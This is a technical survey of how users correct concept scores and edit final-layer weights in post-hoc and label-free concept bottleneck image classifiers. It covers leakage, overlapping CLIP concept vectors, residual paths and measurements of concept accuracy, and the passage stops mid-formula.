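# Correcting and Editing Concepts in Post-hoc and Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models

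## How the models score concepts and what a user can edit

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two stages. It first scores the image on each of a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from those scores. The design appeals to people because someone who knows birds but nothing about neural networks can read the scores, correct a wrong one and get a new prediction. Whether the new prediction reflects what that person meant depends heavily on where the scores came from.

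*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out the version that later work starts from. One of its two tasks used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The paper kept 112 of these attributes as concepts. If the model scores a black wing as red, a casual birder can see the mistake and correct it, even though she may not know the species. When she enters "black", the score for "red wing" falls, the score for "black wing" rises, and the model predicts the species again from the edited scores. The prediction changes to the right species if wing colour was what separated it from the wrong one.

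In a supervised bottleneck, the training images carry true concept labels, and training pushes each concept score towards its own label. The final layer, which turns scores into classes, can learn from the true concept labels, from the concept network's scores, or together with that network. Koh and colleagues found that the model whose final layer had learned from true labels gained most from corrections, though it did slightly worse without them. That makes sense, since a correction gives the final layer the kind of value it was trained on.

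Their other task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, shows a correction at its simplest. The concepts sit on the same ordinal scales that radiologists use, so the radiologist's value for, say, joint space narrowing simply replaces the model's. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale running from 0 to 3. (No radiologist sat at the screen. The dataset's own labels played the expert.)

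For the birds, the final layer takes logits as input, which are unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities between 0 and 1. Certainty would require an infinite logit, so the experimenters set a concept to the 95th percentile of its training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent", a choice they call ad hoc. They also used one answer about wing colour to reset all the wing-colour concepts together, and they left a concept unchanged when the photograph did not show that part of the bird.

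All of this assumes that each score tracks its concept. Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model mainly to predict the arthritis grade, with little weight on the concepts, and replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. That model had concept labels for every training image, which most people who want a concept bottleneck don't have. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note that a task with m concepts multiplies the annotation cost by m, and that 72 of the 123 papers they surveyed used the same dataset, CUB. Post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks are designed to avoid that annotation cost.

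### Post-hoc bottlenecks

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) starts with a pretrained network, called the backbone, and leaves it frozen. The backbone turns an image x into an embedding f(x), a vector of numbers.

Each concept then needs a concept vector c, a direction in embedding space that represents a concept such as stripes. One way to find this vector is to use example images. The researchers run 50 pairs of images, with and without stripes, through the backbone and fit a linear support vector machine (SVM) to the resulting embeddings. The SVM finds a flat boundary between the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept vector. The example images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the training images for concepts.

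The other way needs no example images. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder that share one embedding space. With CLIP's image encoder as the backbone, the text encoder's output for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. The researchers drew the concept words from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph that links "cat" to "whiskers" and "sharp claws".

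The concept score for an image is then

score = ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²

where the top is the dot product of the embedding with the concept vector and the bottom is the squared length of the concept vector. The score counts how many copies of c it takes to reproduce the part of the embedding that lies along c. With c = (2, 0) and f(x) = (3, 5), the score is 6/4 = 1.5, and 1.5 copies of c give (3, 0), the embedding's shadow on that axis. Any real number can come out, negative ones included. Nor does zero mark the line between present and absent, because the formula has no term for the SVM's intercept, the constant that fixes where its boundary lies.

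The final layer scores each class as a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. Its training loss includes an elastic-net penalty, α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂², where w holds the weights and α sets the mix of the two terms. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so a person can list the few concepts that affect a class's score. The concept vectors stay fixed while this layer is trained.

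Koh and colleagues had doubted that linear probes could support corrections. They argued that a probe may predict a concept well from a network's activations without providing a way to alter those activations so that only that concept changes. The post-hoc bottleneck partly answers this objection by making the class depend on the probe's output, which a user can overwrite. Overwriting it may still change other concepts, depending on how far the concept vectors overlap.

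The other obstacle was lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model classified 70.1% of images correctly. The post-hoc bottleneck reached 52.0% with concept vectors from example images and 60.0% with vectors from CLIP's text encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid. They freeze the finished bottleneck and fit a second linear function, r, that takes the embedding f(x) as input. The prediction is then the concept-based total plus r(f(x)). This residual path raises the two versions to 68.0% and 69.1%, only 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points below the original model.

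With the residual added, the concepts alone no longer determine the prediction. If a user lowers the score for "stripes" on an image where the backbone has detected stripes, the concept-based total changes, but the residual path still uses the same embedding, which encodes the stripes. Koh and colleagues had warned of this problem with side channels in general. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual changes the prediction only where the bottleneck gets the class wrong, though they acknowledge that it may dominate when there are too few concepts. Their finding is reassuring for unedited models but provides little evidence about what the residual does after a user overwrites a concept.

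### Label-free bottlenecks

A post-hoc model needs either example images for each concept or CLIP as its backbone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removes both requirements.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* uses GPT-3, a language model, to generate its concepts. For each class, the prompts ask for the features most important for recognising it, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. The raw list is noisy, so the paper filters out concepts longer than 30 characters, concepts too close in meaning to a class name (explaining "cat" by "cat" would be pointless), near-duplicates of other concepts, and concepts that no training image seems to contain, judging by CLIP.

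*Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* next runs all N training images and all M remaining concepts through CLIP and stores the results in a matrix P, where P(i, j) is the dot product of image i's embedding and concept j's text embedding. These scores replace labels from human annotators. The backbone can be any network, and a projection matrix W_c turns its embedding into M concept scores.

To train W_c, they compare two lists of N numbers for each concept: the scores q that the projection gives to the training images, and the matching column p of P. They standardise both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and take the cosine similarity:

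sim = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

Training maximises the sum of these similarities over all concepts. Cubing gives much more weight to the images with the most extreme values, so training mainly pushes the projection to agree with CLIP on the clear cases. Afterwards, the researchers discard every concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a cut-off they chose by hand. The final layer is again sparse and linear, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

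Multiplying all the scores for a concept by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes neither the standardised scores nor the similarity in this objective. Training therefore determines which images score higher than others, and roughly by how much, but not which score means the concept is present. This matters a great deal for corrections. Training also doesn't check whether the concept is actually in the image, so if CLIP gives a high similarity to an image without it, copying that mistake improves the objective.

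The method caught on because it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday objects that earlier concept bottleneck models had not been scaled to, the model scored about 72%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. On CUB, it scored 74.3%, compared with 76.7%, without using the dataset's concept labels for the birds.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) skips the learned projection and feeds CLIP's raw image–text similarities straight to a linear layer. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) also takes its concept scores from CLIP without further concept training. The raw-similarity approach tends to need long concept lists; Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, give the example of 10,000 concepts for 200 classes. *AnyBottle* (2026)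 instead builds a smaller set from an unsupervised pool of concepts, such as the features a sparse autoencoder finds in the backbone, adding them one at a time where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from those of a black-box teacher. This gives a user fewer scores to inspect, but those scores aren't grounded in human labels either.

### Correcting one image, editing every image

A user can intervene in two places. A correction replaces a concept score for one image, while a weight edit changes a concept's weight in the final layer and so applies to every image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues likewise distinguish "local" from "global" edits, and they present global edits as the main gain of their method because corrections must be made separately for each image.

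Oikarinen and colleagues give an example of editing a concept's score and another of editing its weights. Their ImageNet model misclassified a picture of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70. When they set that score to 0, the model predicted "strainer". In another case, the model misclassified a grasshopper as a cricket. The scores looked right and the weights seemed to be at fault, so they chose the concept "a green color", raised its weight for "grasshopper" by an amount Δw and lowered its weight for "cricket" by the same amount. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a cruder weight edit. If every training picture of a table also contains a dog, they set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

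Editing a score and editing a weight have different effects. Write W(i, j) for the weight of concept j in class i. If a user changes the score of concept j by Δs on one image, the total for every class i changes by W(i, j) × Δs on that image, and other images are unaffected. If the user instead changes the weight W(i, j) by Δw, only the total for class i changes, but it changes on all images, by Δw times each image's score for concept j. When scores are standardised, many of them are negative, so raising the weight of "a green color" for "grasshopper" also makes the model less likely to answer "grasshopper" on any image with less green than average. The user may want this effect or may not have considered it. Oikarinen and colleagues advise checking each weight edit on validation images.

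Corrections and weight edits also require different knowledge. A person making a correction has to look at the picture and know whether there is a hat in it, while a person editing a weight has to judge whether hats should count for a class at all, which she can do without seeing any pictures. Weight edits therefore avoid a difficulty that affects every correction in these models.

### Which number means "present"?

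*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the general method for correcting a concept. Let s be the function that converts the model's internal value for a concept into a probability that the concept is present. To set that probability to v, the user replaces the internal value with s⁻¹(v), the value that s maps to v. In a supervised bottleneck, s gets its meaning from training on labels. Post-hoc and label-free models produce what Espinosa Zarlenga calls unbounded scores, and they are built without such a function. If a user says that a hat is absent, someone else still has to decide which score represents its absence.

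In the strainer example, the edit set the hat score to 0. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise their concept scores on the training data, so 0 is the average hat score for ImageNet pictures. Most of those pictures contain no hat, so the average is probably close to the score for a picture without one. For a concept present in half the pictures, the average would fall between the scores for absent and present, and setting the score to 0 would indicate neither.

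Other experimenters choose differently:

- Percentiles of the training scores, as in the bird experiments. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) gives the reason: they keep the new value within the range that the final layer has met before. The trouble, which *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out, is that the model's own score may already be more extreme. A user who confirms that a concept is present can then push its score down.
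- Fixed probabilities. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares several rules, among them 0.05 for absent and 0.95 for present, which avoids the infinite logits of 0 and 1. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of about 2.94. This only works if the scores are logits to begin with.
- A nudge. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a positive offset to every concept that the labels mark as present, rescales the scores and classifies again. Differences between strong and weak examples survive, at least in part, but the size of the offset is one more thing to choose.

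Two researchers who agree about what an image shows could therefore correct the same concept in the same model and get different predicted classes if they choose different values for it. When a correction fails in an experiment, a badly chosen value is always a possible cause.

### Leakage

Another candidate is leakage, which is information in a concept score that helps predict the class but does not indicate whether the concept is present. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, the only concepts are "4" and "5", and the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are absent from every image, so correct concept labels would be the same for all of them and couldn't help predict the class. If continuous scores for "4" and "5" still predict it, they must contain other information, perhaps about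 a faint resemblance in shape.

One can put this more exactly using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. For Espinosa Zarlenga, a concept score Ĉ leaks information about the class Y when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the concept's true label. (A score can also leak information about a different concept, and the same kind of inequality covers that.) *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the surplus directly:

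leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the uncertainty about the class y that remains, first given only the hard, yes-or-no concept values c, and then given the continuous scores ĉ as well. If the scores add no information about y, the difference is zero.

Leakage matters for corrections because replacing a score with a standard value for "present" erases any other information the score carried. In the digit example, a user who correctly marks both "4" and "5" as absent on every image would erase the only information the model had, so accuracy would drop even though she made no mistake. Post-hoc and label-free scores seem especially vulnerable to this because they are continuous by construction. The hybrid model adds a second route for leakage, since its residual path can carry any information in the embedding.

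Espinosa Zarlenga thinks it is a mistake to try to eliminate leakage, as many researchers would like to do. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", for example, a model that uses only clean yes-or-no concepts will be bad at recognising reptiles, whereas a slightly leaky one may recognise them adequately. In Espinosa Zarlenga's view, a slightly leaky model can also respond well to corrections, provided that it is trained to minimise the classification error with all the concepts corrected.

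That condition is hard for the models described above to meet, because training with corrected concepts requires concept labels, which post-hoc and label-free methods are designed to do without. In the standard constructions, the final layer learns only from the model's own scores, so it receives a corrected value for the first time when a user edits a concept.

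## What an edit changes when concept scores overlap

Nearly all of these models end in a linear final layer. As before, correcting concept i changes the total for class k, called its logit, by the concept's weight times the change in its score from sᵢ to sᵢ′:

change in logit(k) = w(k,i) × (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)

The model predicts the class with the highest logit, so to move the prediction from class m to class k, a correction has to close the gap between their logits. Correcting concept i changes this gap in proportion to the difference between its weights in the two classes, w(k,i) − w(m,i). If the two weights are equal, correcting the concept doesn't change the gap. If the concept has zero weight in every class, correcting it doesn't change any logit. Zero weights are common in these sparse layers, so with a long concept list, most corrections leave any given class's logit unchanged.

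The effect of an edit also depends on the number the software uses to represent the user's answer. In an invented example, "hooked bill" has a raw CLIP similarity of 0.22 and a weight of 10 for some class, and the user says the bill is hooked. If the software replaces 0.22 with 0.27, perhaps because that is a high score for this concept on the training images, the logit rises by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If it uses 1.0, because 1 usually means yes, the logit rises by 10 × 0.78 = 7.8. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so the first edit multiplies the odds of this class against any class that gives the concept no weight by about 1.6, and the second multiplies them by about 2,400.

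Setting a concept's score to 1.0 isn't always an extreme edit. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) rescales each concept's CLIP similarities so that the lowest training score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so an edit to 1.0 only sets the concept to its score in the highest-scoring training image.

### Overlapping concept vectors

The formula assumes that the other scores don't change, and in the software they don't. Whether they should change depends on how the concept vectors lie relative to one another.

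Suppose a model has two concepts, "water" and "beach", with unit concept vectors c₁ = (1, 0) for water and c₂ = (0.8, 0.6) for beach. An image has the embedding (0.5, 0.2), and the weights for one class are 2 on water and 1 on beach. The water score is 0.5, and the beach score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. With no constant term, the class logit is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.52 = 1.52.

Now the user decides that water shouldn't count towards this class and sets its weight to zero. The logit falls to 0.52, but 0.40 of that comes from the first coordinate of the embedding, which is the direction of c₁ (water). So more than three quarters of the remaining logit still depends on the water direction, even though the weight on water is zero.

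Before the edit, the two concepts together weight the embedding by 2c₁ + c₂ = (2.8, 0.6). After the edit, this becomes (0.8, 0.6), so the class's sensitivity to the water direction drops by 71%. To bring it to zero, the user would have to set the weight of "water" to −0.8. Anyone reading the weights would then think the model counts water as evidence against the class, when it actually ignores the water direction.

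Corrections run into the same problem. If the user says that this particular picture contains no water, and the software writes in 0, the logit again falls to 0.52, because the beach score keeps the 0.40 it owes to the water direction. (Zero needn't be the right value for "absent", of course, but it keeps the sums short.)

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) supplies a way to see what such a correction implies. Its formula finds an embedding that has a score of zero for concept i and the old scores for all the others:

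edited embedding = e − (cᵢ · e) C G⁺ uᵢ

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is the table of their dot products, G⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse if G has one), and uᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. If the concept vectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1, the formula reduces to plain subtraction, e − (cᵢ · e)cᵢ.

In the example, setting the water score to zero while keeping the full beach score gives (0, 0.87), whereas plain subtraction gives (0, 0.2). The first edit makes the second coordinate more than four times as large as before, and it is unclear whether any photograph has that embedding. Plain subtraction lowers the beach score to 0.12 along with removing the water score, and this lowers the logit.

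The correction "there is no water here" can mean two things. The picture may show a beach with no water, in which case the beach score was right and the logit is 0.52. Or the beach score may have been high only because the model misclassified something else as water, in which case the logit is 0.12. The algebra gives the difference between the two logits, but finding out which reading is correct requires checking pictures or labels.

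When there are more concepts than embedding dimensions, an edited set of scores may not match any possible embedding. If the example had a third concept vector, any two scores would determine the third, provided the vectors point in different directions. Correcting only one score would then give the final layer a combination that no image could have produced. A CLIP embedding has about a thousand numbers at most, so with a list of 10,000 concepts, correcting a single score almost always does this.

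Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their scores as a projection onto the subspace that the concept vectors span. But each score is a separate dot product divided by the squared length of its concept vector, and such scores are coordinates in the subspace only when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). In the example, 0.5 copies of c₁ plus 0.52 copies of c₂ make (0.916, 0.312), not (0.5, 0.2), because the sum counts the part they share twice. The actual coordinates are 0.23 and 0.33. They can be calculated from the scores, so no information is lost, but the difference between scores and coordinates matters to a user who wants to change one concept and not the other.

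One alternative is to score the concepts jointly. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) writes an image's embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors plus a remainder, using a procedure such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the vectors one at a time. This avoids the double counting, but it makes a concept's score depend on the other concepts. If the procedure could pick only one concept for the example image, it would pick "beach", since 0.52 is higher than 0.5. "Water" would then get a score of zero, so deleting it would have no effect.

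Another option is to change the embedding itself. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes several methods of this kind. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the direction it uses from every embedding, and repeats this until a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept. LEACE, a later method, changes the embeddings as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can detect the concept. These methods are much stronger interventions than setting one weight to zero, and earlier work suggests that they also remove information needed for the task.

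Erasing a concept's direction can leave information about that concept in other directions, even orthogonal ones. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a toy example in which one axis of the embedding encodes a verb's grammatical number (singular or plural) and the other encodes its lemma, or dictionary form. Some lemmas occur mostly in the singular and others mostly in the plural. After the number axis is erased, the lemma axis still has a mutual information of 0.88 with number, and the only way to reach zero is to erase the lemma too. The paper concludes that zero is the wrong target, and the same seems true for images. If most waterbirds in the training data stand on water, webbed feet will predict water, and an edit that stops a model from using water should still let it use webbed feet.

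### How often CLIP concepts rise together

Computing the angles between concept vectors requires no images. The correlation between concept scores depends on the images as well as the angles, because features that occur together produce correlated scores even if their vectors are orthogonal.

In a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the CLIP similarities for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" were strongly correlated. Some correlation is expected, because cats and dogs have all three and cars have none. But "tail" also activates on pictures that show only a cat's face, where the score responds to something other than a visible tail. They offer this as an illustration and don't count how often it happens.

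They also measured the average correlation between pairs of concept scores, giving more weight to the concepts that a model relies on. For a baseline post-hoc bottleneck, the average was 0.55 on cats, dogs and cars, with 39 concepts, and 0.30 on the CUB birds, with 226. The bird figure is more useful to people who want to edit fine-grained classifiers, and it means that a typical pair of concepts is still moderately correlated. Neither figure shows how much of the correlation comes from a shared direction in the embedding and how much from features that really do occur together.

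Synonyms are a simpler source of overlap. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) sorted a large vocabulary of concepts into 120 clusters of related words and took the 25 most active concepts for each class. In the median class, those 25 concepts came from 16 clusters. The paper describes this as fairly low redundancy, which seems reasonable for an explanation. Redundancy is more of a problem for an edit, because a user who removes one word may leave a near-synonym in place. Without the paper's calibration module, which controls how much each concept contributes, the median fell to 9 clusters.

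The number of active concepts also limits what a single edit can correct. In the CLIP-based model of *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), an image activates 490 concepts on average, with a median of 190. The paper regards this as a normal consequence of how CLIP spreads information across its embedding, and argues that the top concepts still make good explanations. They may, but editing one of them can still leave most of an error in place. If the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are each 0.3 too high and each has a weight of 1, the logit is 0.9 too high. A user who notices and corrects only "tail" removes a third of that error.

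Kazmierczak and colleagues accept the redundancy and merge correlated concepts into a few nodes, using a weighted sum of the scores and of the minimum and maximum of each pair. To remove a concept, they zero its own weight and the weight of every pair it belongs to, then rescale the rest. This is more thorough than zeroing one weight in a linear layer, but it doesn't change the other concepts' scores. If the "muzzle" score rises whenever a tail is visible, it will still do so after "tail" is removed. In their tests on images with misleading backgrounds, they therefore remove a whole list of background concepts at once.

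### When the concept list can reproduce any linear classifier

With enough concepts, it becomes doubtful whether the weights still mean what they appear to mean for the scores they multiply.

A post-hoc or label-free model usually computes its scores with one matrix, W_c, and its logits with another, W_F. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear steps in a row amount to one:

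logits = W_F W_c f(x) = W f(x)

If the concept vectors span the embedding space, meaning that every vector in it is a weighted sum of them, then a final layer with unrestricted weights can reproduce any linear classifier on the embedding, whatever the concepts are named. This has been called the linearity problem.

Suppose the best classifier for some class uses only the second coordinate of the embedding and ignores the water direction. Because the vectors for "water" and "beach" span the plane, the final layer can reproduce this classifier exactly, with a weight of −1.33 for "water" and 1.67 for "beach". The negative weight cancels the water component of the beach score. If a user now correctly raises the water score by 0.3, the logit falls by 0.4, even though moving the embedding itself in the water direction would not have changed the logit. The formula predicts this drop, but the edit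 has no meaning that the user would recognise.

How many concepts does this take? Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out the answer for k concept vectors chosen at random in an embedding with d dimensions. The expected squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²  when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as dimensions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that fewer may do. If the embeddings all lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random concept vectors are generally enough to rebuild each embedding exactly from its scores, using a pseudoinverse. This is why random concepts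 can give high accuracy.

Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that a linear model's behaviour is independent of its concept set is too strong for short lists. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 labelled concepts with a 1,024-dimensional CLIP embedding, and 170 vectors can't span that space. Their model lost 18 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the concept list constrained it.

Sparsity also constrains the model. Srivastava and colleagues measure it by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. When that number is 5, each class's logit is a sum of only five concept scores on average. Five concept vectors can reproduce very few of the classifiers that a large embedding allows, so the model has much less room to combine concepts into some unrelated direction. A person can also read the whole sum, which matters because the smaller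 weights can affect the prediction. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of those of *Language in a Bottle*. A user who edits only the top five concepts in such a model leaves out others that contribute substantially to its decisions.

Sparsity doesn't make concept vectors orthogonal. The example had only two non-zero weights, and zeroing one left most of the remaining logit in the water direction. Sparsity can also make the choice of concept more arbitrary. If "hair" and "tail" have nearly identical scores, the part of the penalty that drives weights to zero tends to keep one and drop the other, and correcting the dropped one doesn't change the prediction.

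Tapli and colleagues instead propose putting a non-linear step (a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) between two linear layers in the part of the network that computes the scores. The matrices then no longer collapse into one, and accuracy starts to depend on the concept list. However, the final layer is still linear, so the formula for a correction stays the same. The new scores can also still rise together, since the training targets are still similarities from a vision-language model.

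### What a residual path adds

A residual path adds a term to each logit that no concept edit can change. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states this explicitly for its own version, a side-channel whose input keeps its predicted value when someone corrects a concept. Suppose the class in the first example also has a residual equal to 0.6 times the first coordinate. The residual adds 0.3, which brings the logit to 1.82. If the user then sets the weights of both "water" and "beach" to zero, the logit is still 0.3, all of it from the water direction.

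The concept weights in the hybrid model are the same with and without the residual, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the residual afterwards. A correction therefore changes the logits by the same amount in both versions, but the residual can change the gap that the correction has to close. If the residual already puts the wrong class ahead by 3, a correction worth 2 will fail where it might have succeeded without the residual. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ in the hybrid, and that information about an unwanted concept may remain there. The resulting loss of accuracy after an edit has to be measured experimentally, because what the residual has learned can't be worked out from the algebra.

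The residual could have learned very little about the concepts, in which case it would do no harm. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests that the residual's size matters. In its experiments, a model with a 20-dimensional residual responded to corrections even when its training had not taken them into account. With 500 dimensions, accuracy barely changed as the experimenters corrected more concepts. Training that took corrections into account restored the response, but such training needs concept labels. The model's design also differs from the post-hoc hybrid, which simply adds a residual term.

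Other precautions take less work. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* randomly switches off the whole side-channel during training, so that the model learns to rely on the concepts where it can. In both that model and the hybrid, a user can also drop the residual when making a prediction, though this lowers accuracy.

A more responsive model isn't necessarily better, though. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared bottlenecks using a score that is higher when less information bypasses the concepts. Bottlenecks with higher scores gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones. The paper presents this as an association, not a direct measurement of leakage, but it fits the formula, in which a large weight multiplies a user's mistake as much as a correct edit.

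## Measurements of whether the scores track the named concepts

An edit uses the same formula whether or not the original concept score was correct. Checking this requires comparing the score with what the image shows.

### Images of one class, with and without the concept

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for raw CLIP similarities in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They picked a class, such as tiger cats, and a concept closely tied to it, such as "tail". They drew three random sets of images: tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas, which have no tails. For each set, they averaged the images' similarity to the word "tail". They repeated the draw ten times and used nine or ten such combinations per dataset.

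ImageNet provided images of everyday objects, with part labels from a companion dataset, PartImageNet++. MonumAI provided 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch" and "broken pediment". An object detector, Grounding DINO, labeled which CUB bird images showed concepts such as "black wingtips".

| Dataset | Class with the concept, shown | Same class, not shown | Other class, never shown | Failure rate |
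|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which images without the concept had a higher average score than images of the same class with it. The rate expected by chance is 0.50.

On MonumAI and CUB, the averages for images with and without the concept differ by less than 0.1, and on CUB the images without it have the slightly higher average. Changing the class has a much larger effect. The averages for the two sets of images that lack the concept but differ in class are 1.4 apart on MonumAI, 2.9 on CUB and 4.4 on ImageNet.

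An invented example shows why scores have to be compared within a single class. Suppose a test set has 100 tiger cats, 80 of them with a visible tail, and 100 gondolas. A score that responds to cats and ignores tails will be high for every cat and low for every gondola. It would detect tails correctly in 180 of the 200 images, or 90%, yet it couldn't separate the 20 cats without a visible tail from the other 80. People correcting a model often work on images like those 20, because corrections are most useful when an image is atypical of its class.

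Kazmierczak and colleagues also measured AUROC within a class, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Raw CLIP similarities gave 0.550 on MonumAI, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.485 on CUB. A bottleneck that used raw similarities still identified the correct species, out of 200, for 65% of the CUB images.

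Some features of the test put CLIP at a disadvantage. The images without the concept are more often close-ups, which the researchers say raises their scores. For example, a close-up of a cat's face hides the tail but still looks very much like a cat. On CUB, when the detector misses a pied kingfisher's black back, the image goes into the set without the concept, which brings the two sets' average scores closer together. Detector errors can't fully explain the results, though, because the ImageNet labels come from part annotations and the AUROC there is no better. With so few combinations per dataset, a failure rate of 0.40 is hard to tell from 0.50. The test is therefore strong evidence that the class dominates these scores, but weaker evidence that they contain no information about the individual image.

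The researchers tried to recover such information by using images with outlined concepts to find the parts of CLIP's image encoder that respond at the concept's location, then giving those parts more weight in the score. This raised the AUROC to 0.587 on MonumAI, 0.596 on ImageNet and 0.533 on CUB, but most of the failure remained.

### Concept accuracy on expert labels

In an earlier study, *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's scores disagreed with expert labels. They used three datasets with expert-defined concepts and images labeled with the true concepts. They compared CLIP's similarities with those labels, then trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the same similarities.

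| Dataset | Concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 | 24.43% | 75.84% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.02% | 90.14% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 58.85% | 95.63% |

The two columns can differ so much because the classifier only needs scores that are similar within a species and different between species, whether or not they are true. Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts. For one mostly orange bird, the eight highest-scoring concepts included an orange bill, forehead, wing and upper tail, as well as both an orange throat and a black throat. If CLIP does this to every bird of the species, the scores identify the species well, even though a birdwatcher would say half of these concepts are wrong.

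The 24% can't be read as the share of concepts that CLIP can recognise, because it depends heavily on the cut-off for calling a concept "present", and the paper gives none. For the definition of concept accuracy, the paper refers to Koh and colleagues, whose model produced probabilities. CLIP produces similarities, which for that orange bird ranged from 0.246 to 0.292 across the top eight concepts. Most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird, since a wing that is black all over isn't also red, blue or buff. A model that always answered "absent" would therefore score far above 24% if every attribute counted equally, so the figure may partly reflect a rule that calls too many concepts present.

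A comparison within one dataset avoids some of this difficulty. On photographs of white blood cells, the similarities from PLIP, a CLIP-like model for pathology, gave an attribute accuracy of 42.56%. A predictor trained on the attribute labels reached 66.11%. The information was in the images, and the similarities missed a good deal of it. (Training with half of the attribute labels closed most of this gap.)

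In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) avoid the cut-off by using AUC, the same ranking measure as in the within-class test, averaged over all concepts. AUC suits rare concepts and can compare models that output similarities with models that output probabilities. The researchers gave *Language in a Bottle*, label-free bottlenecks and VLG-CBM the experts' concept lists, so that a bad list couldn't cause bad scores. Across three datasets, class accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated. How far the vision-language labels differed from the experts' labels depended on the task.

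A high AUC isn't enough to show that a score is suitable for making corrections. Debole and colleagues rank images from all classes together, and under that ranking the score in the invented example that only responds to cats would have an AUC of 0.92 for "tail". AUC also doesn't identify which value of the score corresponds to "present".

They also measure leakage, by a method that needs true concept labels but no corrections. They sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, they train one linear classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) minus the first's. Then

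LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

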